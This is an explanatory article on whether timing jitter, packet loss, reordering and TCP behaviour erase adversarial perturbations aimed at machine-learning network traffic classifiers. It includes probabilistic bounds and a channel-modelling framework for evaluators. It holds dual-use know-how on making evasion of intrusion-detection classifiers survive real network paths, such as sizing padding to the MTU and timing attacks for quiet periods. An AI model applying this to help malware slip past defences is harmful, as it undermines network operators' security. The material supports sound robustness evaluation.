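# Do timing jitter and packet loss neutralise adversarial network traffic, and how should that risk be modelled?

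## What can change traffic between the sender and the classifier?

Network traffic classification identifies what a connection carries, such as a video call, a file download or an attack, from its packets. Network operators use it to prioritise traffic, plan capacity and detect intrusions. Encryption hides the content of a growing share of packets, so classifiers rely on the packets' size, direction and timing. Machine-learning models do this well, but a sender can fool them. Adversarial network traffic is traffic whose packet sizes, timings or order someone has altered so that a model mislabels it.

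The altered packets usually cross part of a network before they reach the classifier. Links delay packets by varying amounts, lose some and deliver others out of order. Each of these effects changes some of the quantities that a classifier uses but not others.

### Flows and features

Most classifiers label a flow rather than a single packet. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, defines a flow as the packets that pass an observation point within some time interval and have certain properties in common. An observation point is a place where a device can record packets, such as a tapped line or a router port. The common properties are usually the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol, which is typically TCP, which resends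 lost packets, or UDP, which does not. A two-way flow combines both directions of the conversation.

The table below shows an invented flow, a short encrypted exchange between a client and a server. Every packet takes exactly 11.5 milliseconds (ms) to cross the network. The last two columns give the inter-arrival times (the gaps between successive packets) that two sensors would record.

| Packet | Direction | Size (bytes) | Time beside the client (ms) | Gap beside the client (ms) | Gap beside the server (ms) |
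|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | to server | 60 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | to client | 60 | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| 3 | to server | 52 | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| 4 | to server | 569 | 27 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | to client | 1,500 | 53 | 26 | 3 |
| 6 | to client | 1,500 | 54 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | to client | 820 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | to server | 132 | 60 | 5 | 28 |
| 9 | to server | 410 | 62 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | to client | 1,240 | 90 | 28 | 5 |

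Software computes features, the numbers that go into the model, from such a record. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) sorts them into packet sizes, timing, volume and protocol details. The example flow, measured beside the client, has 6,343 bytes in total, a mean packet size of 634 bytes and a mean gap between packets of 10 ms. Many recent classifiers also take the individual sizes, gaps and directions of the first N packets, in order.

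*Adversarial Network Traffic* (Sadeghzadeh, Shiravi and Jalili, 2020) divides classifier inputs into three kinds: the bytes of one packet, the bytes of the first few packets of a flow, and a time series of packet sizes or the gaps between packets. Jitter directly changes the gaps but not the bytes inside a packet. Pekár and colleagues similarly note that packet sizes are fairly stable under congestion, while timing reflects queuing, jitter and the sensor's position as well as the application's own rhythm.

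### Changing packets and changing numbers

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to traffic, chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. A sender can lengthen a packet with padding, insert a dummy packet or delay a packet by a few milliseconds. The sender faces constraints that do not arise with images. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues point out that a live flow unfolds over time and two parties produce it, so neither knows the whole flow in advance. They therefore computed one universal perturbation from traffic collected earlier and injected it into each new flow.

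A malware author may want the malware's traffic to pass an intrusion detection system as harmless. A user in a censored country may want a forbidden service to resemble a permitted one, and the developer of an ordinary application may want its packets to get the priority that a network gives to video calls. The technical question is the same in all three cases, though a defender will hope for a different answer in each.

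Many experiments never send a perturbed packet. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) distinguish feature-space attacks, which edit the model's input vector, from problem-space attacks, which edit the traffic itself. Their example of a problem-space attack is lengthening one packet to raise the "maximum packet length" feature. The change must still mislead the model after the software has extracted and pre-processed the features.

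Suppose the sender in the example flow pads packet 8 to 700 bytes to raise the maximum client-to-server packet size from 569 bytes. The padding also raises the total to 6,911 bytes and the mean to 691. An experimenter who edits the feature vector can change the maximum alone. Because the edit never crosses a network, delay and loss cannot affect it. A success rate measured in feature space is therefore no evidence that a perturbation survives a real path.

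### What happens to a packet on the way

The first disturbance comes from the sender's machine. A program may hand over packet 9 2 ms after packet 8, but the operating system and the network card determine when each packet leaves. *IP Packet Delay Variation Metric for IP Performance Metrics (IPPM)* (Demichelis and Chimento, 2002) distinguishes "host time", which the software records, from "wire time", when the packet is on the link. It divides the difference between them into a constant part and a variable part, and only the variable part changes the spacing between packets.

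Queues in routers can turn evenly spaced packets into a long pause followed by a clump. Morton and Claise (2009), in *Packet Delay Variation Applicability Statement*, describe a laboratory test in which a burst of competing traffic filled a queue while test packets arrived every 20 ms. Five successive packets waited 85, 65, 45, 25 and 5 ms. These delays imply that the packets left the queue with a gap of 105 ms before the first, gaps of roughly zero between the five, and a gap of 15 ms after the last.

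Wireless hops can bunch packets even without a competing burst. *One-Way Delay Model for 5G Low Latency, High Data Rate Communications* (Hassani, Heemstra de Groot and colleagues, 2026) models a 5G base station and tests the model in simulation. Packets for a phone wait at the base station until its scheduler grants them radio capacity. The base station then sends several packets together in one transport block, which removes the gaps between them. If the phone cannot decode the block, the base station retransmits it, which delays every packet inside. After three failed retransmissions, the system discards the block.

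A retransmission of that kind happens on the radio link, below the level at which most sensors record packets, so it usually shows up only as extra delay. With TCP, by contrast, the sending computer retransmits lost data in a new packet, which a sensor may count.

Packets can also arrive out of order. In *Packet Reordering Metrics*, Morton, Ciavattone and colleagues (2006) give the example of packets that arrive in the order 1, 2, 4, 5, 3. Packet 3 counts as reordered because it arrived after packets 4 and 5. The causes they list include parallel routes with slightly different transit times, network devices that spread one stream over several processors, and link-layer retransmission.

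Packet sizes mostly stay the same between the sender and the classifier. Pekár and colleagues note two exceptions: fragmentation, in which a device splits a packet into smaller ones, and tunnelling, in which it adds another header to the packet.

The sensor adds the last disturbance. Pekár and colleagues warn that if it records times to the nearest millisecond, packets 100 microseconds apart can appear simultaneous. Busy sensors often keep only one packet in N, which lengthens the measured gaps and can miss short flows entirely. A sensor that kept every other packet of the example flow, starting with the first, would report a mean gap of 15.5 ms instead of 10 ms. Sensors also close a flow record after a period of silence, typically 15 to 30 seconds on fast networks, so one conversation with a long pause is recorded as two flows.

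All of this together, from the point of perturbation to the recorded packet, is the channel.

### Delay, jitter and loss as measured quantities

The one-way delay of a packet is the time of its receipt, R, minus the time of its sending, T. Jitter is variation in that delay from packet to packet. Demichelis and Chimento, whose document is the IETF's RFC 3393, avoid the word "jitter" where they can, because some engineers use it for deviation from a clock signal. They define delay variation as the difference between the one-way delays of two selected packets. For consecutive packets, Morton and Claise write it out as

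D₂ − D₁ = (R₂ − R₁) − (T₂ − T₁).

The gap between two packets at the receiver equals their gap at the sender plus the change in delay from the first packet to the second. In the example, packets 8 and 9 leave 2 ms apart. If both take 20 ms, they still arrive 2 ms apart, because a constant delay cancels out. If packet 8 takes 12 ms and packet 9 takes 20 ms, the gap grows to 10 ms. If those delays are swapped, as can happen on a path with parallel routes, packet 9 arrives 6 ms before packet 8.

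Two paths with the same range of delays can change the gaps between packets by different amounts. Morton and Claise compare two sequences of eleven packets in which delay ranges from 100 to 150 ms. In one, delay rises and falls in steps of 10 ms, so no gap changes by more than that. In the other, which also loses a packet, delay varies irregularly and gaps change by up to 40 ms. The second path would be far more disruptive to a classifier that uses inter-arrival times.

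*A One-Way Loss Metric for IP Performance Metrics (IPPM)*, the IETF's RFC 7680 (Almes, Kalidindi and colleagues, 2016), defines a packet's loss as 0 if it arrives within a stated waiting time and 1 if it does not. Packets that arrive corrupted count as lost. Almes and colleagues also warn that an overloaded measuring instrument can drop packets that the network delivered. A classifier's sensor can fail in the same way.

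Delay variation is undefined when either packet of a pair is lost, and Morton and Claise show that comparing consecutive packets produces no values if every second packet is lost. A classifier still computes the gap between whichever packets arrive, and if it reads the first N packets, each loss moves every later packet up a place. Jitter figures computed from packet pairs therefore omit the distortion that loss causes.

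Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen (2025), in *Towards Reliable Connectivity*, measured delays on two operators' 5G networks and two satellite networks, Starlink and OneWeb, while driving around Copenhagen. They sent a packet every 2 ms in each direction. The table gives the one-way delays in milliseconds, first towards the vehicle and then away from it. "Outage" marks delays above 500 ms or lost coverage.

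| Network | Suburban median | Suburban 99th percentile | Urban median | Urban 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G operator A | 13 / 15 | 21 / 28 | 13 / 17 | 63 / 137 |
| 5G operator B | 15 / 24 | 20 / 212 | 15 / 22 | 31 / 131 |
| Starlink | 26 / 32 | outage | 36 / 43 | outage |
| OneWeb | 58 / 88 | outage | 57 / 89 | outage |

On operator A's suburban link towards the vehicle, the slowest one per cent of packets took at least 8 ms longer than the median. On its urban link from the vehicle, they took at least 120 ms longer, which is several times the longest gap in the example flow. The satellite outages occurred largely because buildings and trees blocked the moving antennas' view of the sky.

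Casparsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks*, also sampled Starlink every 2 ms, but from a fixed installation, which gives a cleaner view of jitter. They found a 15-second cycle. At the start of each cycle, delay on the link from the user spiked to an average of 74 ms above the mean. Delay was disturbed for about the first 140 ms and the last 75 ms of the cycle, and steadier in between. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a drone, with round trips generally under 50 ms and spikes of up to 140 ms about every 13 seconds. Jitter on such a link is partly periodic, so a short flow may miss the spikes.

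Loss was rare in another drone test. *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild* (2026) records 29 packets lost out of 5,159 on a cellular link (0.56 per cent) and 25 out of 3,627 on Starlink (0.69 per cent). If packets were lost independently at the cellular rate, about 5 per cent of ten-packet flows would lose at least one packet.

Wired paths are usually steadier. Casparsen and colleagues, relying on earlier measurements, treated the ground part of their route as roughly constant and attributed most of the variation to the satellite part. But how steady a wired path is depends on load, as the 85 ms wait in the laboratory queue shows.

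### Why the observation point matters

Only the part of the path before the sensor can alter a perturbation. Suppose the client in the example is the adversary and delays packet 9 by 15 ms. A sensor on the client's local network records that delay almost unchanged, because only the client's scheduler and a short link have acted on it. A sensor beside the server records the same packet after it has passed through every queue and radio hop on the route. Classifiers that use data from these two sensors may therefore disagree about the flow even if they run the same model.

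Packet loss further along the path can still affect what a sensor close to the sender records. If the network loses packet 4 beyond the client-side sensor, the client's TCP software sends the data again, and that sensor records two packets of 569 bytes where the server-side sensor records one. The extra packet changes the client-side sensor's packet count and byte total, and shifts the position of every later packet.

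Constant delay cancels out of the gap between packets travelling in the same direction, but it is part of the gap between packets travelling in opposite directions. This is why the table's last two columns differ even though the example has no jitter or loss. Beside the client, the 26 ms gap before packet 5 consists of a 23 ms round trip and 3 ms of work by the server. Beside the server, only the 3 ms remain, and the long gaps come before packets 3 and 8 instead. A classifier trained on traffic from one observation point may therefore do badly at another, even without an adversary.

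No single sensor can recover the full history of the traffic. Morton and colleagues observe that a packet may be out of order at one point on the path and lost at a later one, and that nobody can tell this from the destination. To learn what a channel did to a perturbation, an evaluator needs recordings from both ends of the channel.

### Survival, erasure and continued error

A sender perturbs a flow, the channel randomly delays, drops and reorders its packets, and the classifier labels the flow it receives. The sender cannot choose or predict exactly which packets the channel will affect or by how much.

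Enough of the perturbation may reach the observation point to produce the label the adversary wanted. Alternatively, the channel may erase the perturbation and restore the correct label. For example, jitter may swamp an added delay of a few milliseconds, so the classifier again recognises a video call. Or the channel may erase the perturbation and the classifier may still be wrong, because the same jitter would have made it mislabel the call even without tampering.

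The classifier's output alone doesn't show whether the adversary or the network caused an error. An experiment can separate the two causes by sending unperturbed copies of the same flows through the same channel and counting how often they also receive the label the adversary wanted.

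## How can jitter, delay and loss undo an adversarial perturbation?

Whether a perturbation survives depends first on which property of the traffic the sender changed. *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (2020) describes a method that changes the timings and sizes of live packets and inserts dummy packets. *Amoeba* (2023), a method for evading censorship, also splits packets into smaller ones but keeps the data in order. *NETGUISE* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) allows only padding and added delay. Jitter changes packet times, loss changes which packets are recorded, and TCP can change times, order and sizes when it resends or merges data.

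### Added delay

Suppose two successive packets in the same direction would normally leave at times T₁ and T₂. The sender holds them back by δ₁ and δ₂, and the path adds jitter J₁ and J₂. Constant delay cancels out, as the previous section showed, so the sensor records a gap of

(T₂ − T₁) + (δ₂ − δ₁) + (J₂ − J₁).

Any delay that the sender adds equally to both packets also cancels out, so only differences between the added delays can influence a classifier that uses gaps. Jitter in the channel changes the gaps too. If each packet's jitter is independent with standard deviation s, the error in each gap has a standard deviation of about 1.4s.

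A constant delay still changes the timing between packets travelling in opposite directions, but it shifts the clean and perturbed flows equally. It therefore cannot erase the difference between them, though it may change the class assigned to both.

In a two-way exchange, delaying one packet also delays later ones. If the client in the previous section's example flow holds back packet 4 by 10 ms, the server answers 10 ms later, so packets 5 to 10 are all late. In a capture taken next to the client, only the gap before packet 4 changes.

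Loss can erase an added delay. If three packets are due at 0, 10 and 20 ms and the sender delays the middle one by 2 ms, the gaps become 12 and 8 ms. If the network then drops the middle packet, the sensor records a single gap of 20 ms, whether or not the sender delayed it. If TCP resends the packet after a timeout, the wait can be long enough to hide a change of a few milliseconds. *A multimodal and perturbation-aware learning approach for robust traffic classification* (Guarino, Bovenzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a timeout of one second in its simulations.

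A 5G base station that bunches packets together has a similar effect without losing any, because it also removes gaps that the sender created on purpose.

### Padding

Jitter alters packet timing but not packet length, so it leaves padding intact. When Wu and colleagues tested attacks under about 2 ms of scheduling jitter, success rates fell about half as much for attacks that relied mainly on padding as for those that relied on timing.

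Fragmentation is a greater danger. Every link has a maximum transmission unit (MTU), the size of the largest packet it can carry, often 1,500 bytes. Suppose a sender pads a packet to 1,500 bytes and a tunnel then adds 60 bytes of headers. If a device fragments this 1,560-byte IPv4 packet, it produces packets of 1,500 and 80 bytes. The sensor records two packets where the adversary planned one, and every later packet moves back one place in the sequence. Wu and colleagues therefore cap the padding so that each packet, including tunnel headers, fits within the path's MTU.

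Segment merging can change packet sizes even when no packet is too large. TCP decides how to divide a program's data into packets. Under the Nagle algorithm, it holds small pieces of data until the receiver acknowledges earlier data or enough has accumulated to fill a packet. *Rosetta* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from replayed traffic. On a local network, a flow had packets of 517, 51, 163, 380, 161, 48 and 46 bytes. On a route from the United States to China, the same data arrived in three packets of 517, 514 and 175 bytes. The 514-byte packet combines three of the original packets, with two 40-byte sets of headers removed (51 + 163 + 380 − 80 = 514).

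If a program had padded the 51-byte packet to 151 bytes, the merged packet would have been 614 bytes. The 100 extra bytes would still have counted towards the flow's total, but no 151-byte packet would have reached the sensor. Padding that a tunnel adds after TCP has formed the packets avoids this problem, unless the tunnel runs over TCP.

Constant delay can also change packet sizes through merging, because a longer round trip gives TCP more time to collect data while it waits for each acknowledgement. Xie and colleagues report a case in which raising the delay from 0 to 50 ms cut a model's accuracy from 99 to 55 per cent, even though the model used only packet lengths.

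Padding adds traffic, so it can cause loss too, and on a busy link that loss may damage the perturbation. Wu and colleagues sent 20 altered flows at a time through a bottleneck of 50 megabits per second in each direction. When the original traffic would have used 75 per cent of the capacity, the altered traffic used 92.9 per cent and the queue dropped nothing. When the original traffic would have used all of it, the altered traffic needed 123.7 per cent and the queue dropped 1.84 per cent of packets.

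### Dummy packets and split packets

A dummy packet adds an entry to the sensor's record. Jitter can change when that entry appears but cannot remove it. The change in timing may also alter the entry's order relative to traffic in the other direction. For example, a dummy that should pass the sensor 2 ms before a server's reply may pass just after it.

If the network drops the dummy packet, the whole perturbation disappears and the later packets return to the positions they would have had in the clean flow. TCP resends dummy data that the sender placed inside a TCP connection, as it would any other data, but nothing replaces a separate packet that the sender injected outside the reliable stream.

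TCP can also merge dummy data with real data, which keeps the flow's total size inflated but removes the extra packet from the count. Merging does even more damage to a perturbation that splits packets. If a program writes one packet's data in three pieces to produce three packets, the Nagle algorithm may recombine the second and third pieces.

### Altered order

Suppose a sender swaps two packets and sends them 1 ms apart. If each packet receives independent Gaussian jitter with a standard deviation of 2 ms, they arrive in their original order in about 36 per cent of runs. The same jitter swaps an unperturbed pair equally often, so the swapped order appears in about 64 per cent of runs with the perturbation and 36 per cent without it, a difference of only 28 percentage points. This jitter would almost never reverse packets sent 10 ms apart, and a single first-in, first-out queue never reorders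 packets, however long it delays them.

The software beside the sensor can also erase the perturbation on every path if it reassembles the TCP stream before computing features, because reassembly restores the original order. In *When Handshakes Go Dark*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that reads packets one by one without reassembly, so an altered order would remain in its input.

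The methods above make little use of deliberate reordering. Wu and colleagues forbid it, and *Amoeba* requires the data to travel in the correct order. Accidental reordering matters more because it disturbs every other kind of perturbation.

### One lost packet and a fixed window

When a classifier reads only the first N packets, one lost packet moves every later packet up one position. In the earlier example flow, the sender padded packet 8 from 132 to 700 bytes. The table shows the packet sizes in bytes that a sensor records for that flow if the network drops packet 5 before it reaches the sensor.

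| Position in the record | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 569 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 820 | 700 | 410 | 1,240 |
| Packet 5 lost and not resent | 569 | 1,500 | 820 | 700 | 410 | 1,240 | empty |
| Packet 5 lost and resent after packet 7 | 569 | 1,500 | 820 | 1,500 | 700 | 410 | 1,240 |

Without a repair, the padded packet moves to position 7 and an ordinary 410-byte packet takes its place at position 8. The padding itself is unchanged, but a model that depends on position receives a different pattern. If a repair arrives before the client's next packet, the padded packet returns to position 8, but positions 6 and 7 are still wrong.

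Guan and colleagues measured how much such shifts affect a classifier that uses the first 64 packets and ignores timing. They used clean flows from two sets of encrypted web traffic and changed only the test data. When they dropped each packet with a probability of 5 per cent, accuracy fell by 2.15 percentage points on one set and 0.80 on the other. At 20 per cent loss, it fell by up to 9.56 and 6.24 points. Duplicating packets with a probability of 20 per cent lowered accuracy by at most 1.46 points.

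Those duplicates came directly after the originals, which is less disruptive than what TCP usually does. Xie and colleagues found that retransmission can move packets several positions and repeat whole sequences of them. In one of their examples, seven packets arrived in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 7, 4, 5.

The effect of packet loss also depends on whether it happens before or after the sensor. Guarino and colleagues simulated retransmission for a classifier that reads header fields from the first ten packets with data, plus the first 576 bytes of content. When packets were lost after the sensor, it recorded both copies, and performance on two sets of mobile-app traffic changed by less than 1 per cent. When packets were lost before the sensor, it recorded only the late copy, and performance on one of those sets fell by up to 32 per cent. They attribute the fall to packets arriving out of position.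 A perturbation that depends on packet positions should likewise be more likely to survive when most of the loss happens after the sensor.

### Means, extremes and sequences

The software that computes features can suppress or amplify a disturbance. If 30 packets are sent 20 ms apart over a path with independent jitter of 2 ms, each recorded gap has an error of about 2.8 ms, but the mean gap has an error of about 0.1 ms. The mean gap equals the time between the first and last packets divided by 29, so the jitter of the 28 packets in between cancels out.

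The same cancellation weakens some perturbations. If the sender delays every second packet by 10 ms, the gaps alternate between 30 and 10 ms, but the mean gap rises by only about 0.3 ms. To change the mean substantially, the sender must stretch the whole flow. Adding 2 ms to every gap would raise the mean by 2 ms, which is easy to distinguish from an error of 0.1 ms.

In a flow with 29 gaps, jitter alone typically raises the largest gap to about 26 ms and lowers the smallest to about 14 ms. A sender who lengthens one gap from 20 to 23 ms to raise the maximum will usually achieve little, because jitter produces larger gaps even in the clean flow.

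Jitter does not change a flow's maximum packet size, but losing one packet can. In the example flow, the padding on packet 8 sets the maximum client-to-server size, so only the loss of that packet can change it. The maximum then returns to 569 bytes, unless TCP resends the data at the same size.

A sequence model reads packet sizes and gaps in order, so it can use patterns that a mean or a maximum hides. An adversary can exploit those patterns, but the perturbation is then vulnerable to any shift in the packets' positions. The effect of jitter depends on whether the model uses timing. Guarino and colleagues added timing noise with a standard deviation of up to 30 per cent of the longest gap in each data set. On the two sets for which they give figures, performance changed by between −1 and +1.8 per cent. However, their model could also use packet sizes and content, and their simulated jitter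 only lengthened gaps, whereas real jitter also shortens them. A perturbation of timing alone would probably have had little effect on such a model even without jitter.

### A limit on what a timing perturbation can achieve

For some kinds of jitter, there is a mathematical limit on the net evasion rate that any timing perturbation can achieve. The net evasion rate is the evasion rate (the share of perturbed flows that receive the label the adversary wants) minus the share of clean flows that receive the same label after crossing the same channel.

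If the channel adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation s to each arrival time, repeated runs of the clean flow produce one probability distribution of arrival times, and repeated runs of the perturbed flow produce another. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. The arrival times that a classifier labels "video call" form one such set, so the perturbation cannot change the probability of that label by more than the total variation distance, whatever model and features the classifier uses.

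With a single packet, the two distributions are bell curves of equal width whose centres lie d apart. They cross at the midpoint. The largest difference in probability belongs to the set of all arrival times beyond that point. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The perturbed curve puts a probability of Φ(d/2s) beyond the midpoint and the clean curve puts 1 − Φ(d/2s) there, so the difference is

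2Φ(d/2s) − 1.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best way to tell two distributions apart, implies that no other set gives a larger difference. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applies the lemma to Gaussians with different means to prove guarantees for classifiers whose defenders deliberately add noise.

For n packets with added delays δ₁, …, δₙ, the single-packet formula still applies, with d equal to the Euclidean length of the delay vector, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). Independent jitter of equal size is the same in every direction of the n-dimensional space, so one can rotate the axes until the delay vector lies along one of them. The clean and perturbed distributions then differ only along that axis, as they do for a single packet.

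If a classifier uses the gaps between packets, the evaluator should subtract the mean added delay before computing d, because a delay common to all packets doesn't change the gaps. Suppose the sender transmits 30 packets and delays every second one by 10 ms. The mean added delay is 5 ms, so each packet deviates from it by 5 ms, and d = 5 × √30 ≈ 27.4 ms. This value of d gives the following limits.

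| Standard deviation of jitter, s | Largest possible change in the probability of any label |
|---|---|
| 2 ms | about 1 |
| 5 ms | 0.99 |
| 10 ms | 0.83 |
| 20 ms | 0.51 |
| 50 ms | 0.22 |

If clean flows receive the target label 5 per cent of the time under 50 ms of jitter, perturbed flows can receive it at most 27 per cent of the time. With 2 ms of jitter, the limit is too high to rule anything out.

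Jitter of 5 ms is as large as each packet's deviation from the mean, yet the limit is still 0.99. The jitter scatters in all directions, but the perturbation follows one known pattern across 30 packets, so a classifier can combine the evidence from every packet. The value of d grows with the square root of the number of packets. An alternating pattern of the same strength over only four packets has a d of 10 ms, and the limit at 5 ms of jitter falls to 0.68.

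An evaluator who measures the perturbation on the gaps between packets might wrongly treat the errors in those gaps as independent. For jitter of 20 ms, that calculation gives 0.66 instead of 0.51. The errors are correlated because one late packet lengthens the gap before it and shortens the gap after it. An alternating perturbation changes the gaps in the same way, so jitter hides it better than the mistaken calculation suggests.

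The formula gives an upper limit, and the effect on a real classifier may be far smaller. For example, if the sender delays only packets 16 to 30, each by 10 ms, d is again 27.4 ms and the limit at 20 ms of jitter is 0.51. But this changes the average length of only one gap, the one between packets 15 and 16. For a classifier that uses only that gap, the possible change is at most 0.14. The formula also doesn't limit the effect of padding, because jitter doesn't hide differences in packet size.

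### Correlated and heavy-tailed jitter

Packets that cross the same queue a moment apart tend to have similar delays, so their delays are correlated. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) gives the exact total variation distance for Gaussian noise with any correlation. The formula has the same form, but d/s is replaced by a weighted length that measures each part of the perturbation relative to the noise in that direction.

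The table applies this to three timing changes in a 30-packet flow. The jitter has a standard deviation of 20 ms in both columns. In the second column, neighbouring packets' jitter has a correlation of 0.9, and each further place of separation multiplies the correlation by 0.9.

| Timing change | Limit with independent jitter | Limit with correlated jitter |
|---|---|---|
| Every second packet held back by 10 ms | 0.51 | about 1 |
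| Packets 16 to 30 held back by 10 ms | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Every gap lengthened by 0.58 ms | 0.51 | 0.24 |

Correlated jitter moves neighbouring packets together, which reduces the typical error in the gap between them from about 28 ms to about 9 ms. A rapid alternation in the gaps therefore stands out, but a gradual stretch of the flow resembles the slow drift in delay that the channel produces. Predicting whether a path will erase a given perturbation requires knowing how the jitter is correlated as well as how large it is.

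The Gaussian formula can mislead when jitter is heavy-tailed, meaning that most delays are close to the usual value and a few are extreme. Suppose jitter has a standard deviation of 2 ms for 98 per cent of packets and 141 ms for the other 2 per cent. The overall standard deviation is 20 ms, for which the formula gives a limit of 0.51. But about 55 per cent of 30-packet flows contain no badly delayed packet, and in most of the others all but a few packets arrive almost on time. A classifier can still recognise the alternating pattern from those packets, so the true limit is close to 1. Using the standard deviation alone could similarly exaggerate the protection jitter provides on the urban 5G links described earlier, where a few packets took far longer than the rest.

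### How often a pattern arrives whole

If the network drops each packet independently with probability p, a pattern that depends on k particular packets arrives intact with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The first row of the table uses the loss rate reported in the previous section for the drone's cellular link.

| Loss rate | Pattern needs 5 packets | Pattern needs 10 packets | Pattern needs 30 packets |
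|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 per cent | 97% | 95% | 84% |
| 2 per cent | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 5 per cent | 77% | 60% | 21% |

For a model that depends on packet position, k must include the packets that the sender did not alter. Suppose the sender pads packets 3, 8 and 20. At 2 per cent loss, all three arrive 94 per cent of the time, but they arrive in their intended positions only if none of the first 20 packets is missing, which happens 67 per cent of the time. Real losses often come in bursts, which leaves more flows with no missing packets for the same average loss rate.

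For perturbations that work without loss, these percentages are closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on how often the perturbation succeeds. If every packet in the classifier's window arrives and nothing else has changed, the classifier receives exactly the input the adversary intended. If a packet is missing, the perturbation may or may not still work. Loss makes the clean and perturbed flows identical only when it removes every altered packet. At a loss rate of 20 per cent, a flow with five padded packets has about a 0.03 per cent chance of losing all five.

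Spreading a timing change over more packets makes it easier to detect despite jitter that varies independently between packets, but it also makes it more likely that at least one of them will be lost.

### Why small perturbations near a boundary are fragile

A decision boundary separates inputs that a classifier labels one way from those it labels another. A method that searches for the smallest successful perturbation stops just past that boundary, so even slight jitter can push the flow back across it.

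If the boundary is nearly flat, only the jitter perpendicular to it affects the label. A perturbed flow that lies a distance m beyond the boundary then keeps its label with probability Φ(m/s), where s is the standard deviation of that jitter. When m is much smaller than s, this probability is about 50 per cent, even if the jitter is small. A flow 4 ms beyond the boundary keeps its label 98 per cent of the time when the jitter is 2 ms, but only 58 per cent of the time when it is 20 ms.

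A perturbation can reach the limit derived above only if the boundary is flat, the perturbation crosses it at a right angle, and the boundary lies halfway between the clean flow and the perturbed one. A minimal perturbation moves the flow only just past the boundary. In the example with 2 ms of jitter, its net evasion rate is about 0.5, although the limit is close to 1.

The flatness of real boundaries has to be measured. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tested the assumption of a flat boundary on image classifiers, using their error rate in Gaussian noise to predict the distance to the nearest error. The predicted distance was 0.081 in one case, where the distance found was 0.159, and 0.246 in another, where the distance found was 0.189. A flat boundary was thus a usable approximation for those models, but the predicted distance could be wrong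 by a factor of about two. If the adversarial region is instead a narrow pocket, noise can push the flow out in many directions, and fewer than half of the minimal perturbations survive.

Radio experiments suggest that noise can undo some perturbations much more easily than others of similar size. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Sandler, Relich and colleagues perturbed the input of a model that identifies how a radio signal encodes data, then added Gaussian noise in simulation. As the noise increased, perturbations designed to work on any signal, or on any signal of one class, eventually had no effect, and the model was as accurate as it was on clean signals with equal noise. Perturbations computed for each signal still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation. The method used to compute them increases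 the model's error as far as a size limit allows, which probably moves the signal further past the decision boundary than a general-purpose perturbation can.

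## How do you model a channel the adversary does not control?

Each calculation above assumed one kind of jitter or one fixed loss rate. To predict what happens on a real path, an evaluator needs a fuller channel model, which gives the probability of each observation the sensor might record after the sender transmits a particular flow.

### The channel as a probability distribution

Let x be the flow that the sender would normally transmit, with its packet sizes, times and directions, and let x′ be the same flow after the perturbation. Let θ be the network conditions, such as the base delay, jitter, loss rate and capacity of each link. The channel model is a probability kernel K(y | x′, θ), which gives the probability that the sensor records y when the sender transmits x′ under conditions θ.

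Suppose a sender transmits two packets over a path that has no jitter and drops each packet independently with probability 2 per cent. The kernel assigns probability 96.04 per cent to the record with both packets, 1.96 per cent to each of the two records with only one packet, and 0.04 per cent to the empty record.

If f is the classifier and t is the label the adversary wants, the net evasion rate for this flow is

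P(f(Y′) = t) − P(f(Y) = t),

where Y′ is a random record from K(· | x′, θ) and Y is one from K(· | x, θ). An evaluator can estimate each term by running the flow through the channel many times. For a rate near 50 per cent, 400 independent runs give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

The record depends on x′, θ and a set of random draws, ω, which determine things like which packets the network drops. An adversary does not control the channel if ω is independent of the adversary's choice of x′. This rules out an adversary who foresees that the network will drop packet 8 and pads packet 9 instead. The outcome can still depend on x′. For example, a longer packet takes longer to transmit.

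Attack designs often leave K out. The optimisation in *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* feeds the perturbed flow straight to the classifier, so it assumes that y = x′. Research on flow watermarks has long modelled the channel explicitly. A watermark is a pattern, usually of small delays, that a device adds to a flow so that a detector can recognise the flow elsewhere. In the general model of *Multi-Flow Attacks Against Network Flow Watermarks* (2012), a device alters the flow, the network or an opponent distorts it, and a detector then tests for the pattern. An adversarial perturbation has to survive the same jitter, loss and repacketisation, although the classifier that receives it is not designed to detect it.

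### What the adversary can know or choose

An adversary who has measured the path may know θ (for example, that jitter is 5 ms) but not ω (which packets will be late), and can design a perturbation for that θ. An adversary who knows only how conditions vary from path to path must choose one perturbation for all paths, and the evaluator has to average over θ as well as ω.

Some adversaries can influence θ by choosing when and where to send. Suppose a perturbation succeeds 70 per cent of the time on a quiet path and 20 per cent on a congested one, and the path is congested half the time. The average success rate is 45 per cent, but an adversary who waits for quiet periods achieves 70 per cent. An average over all hours therefore understates the risk. The channel is still uncontrolled in the sense used here, because the adversary does not control the random draws.

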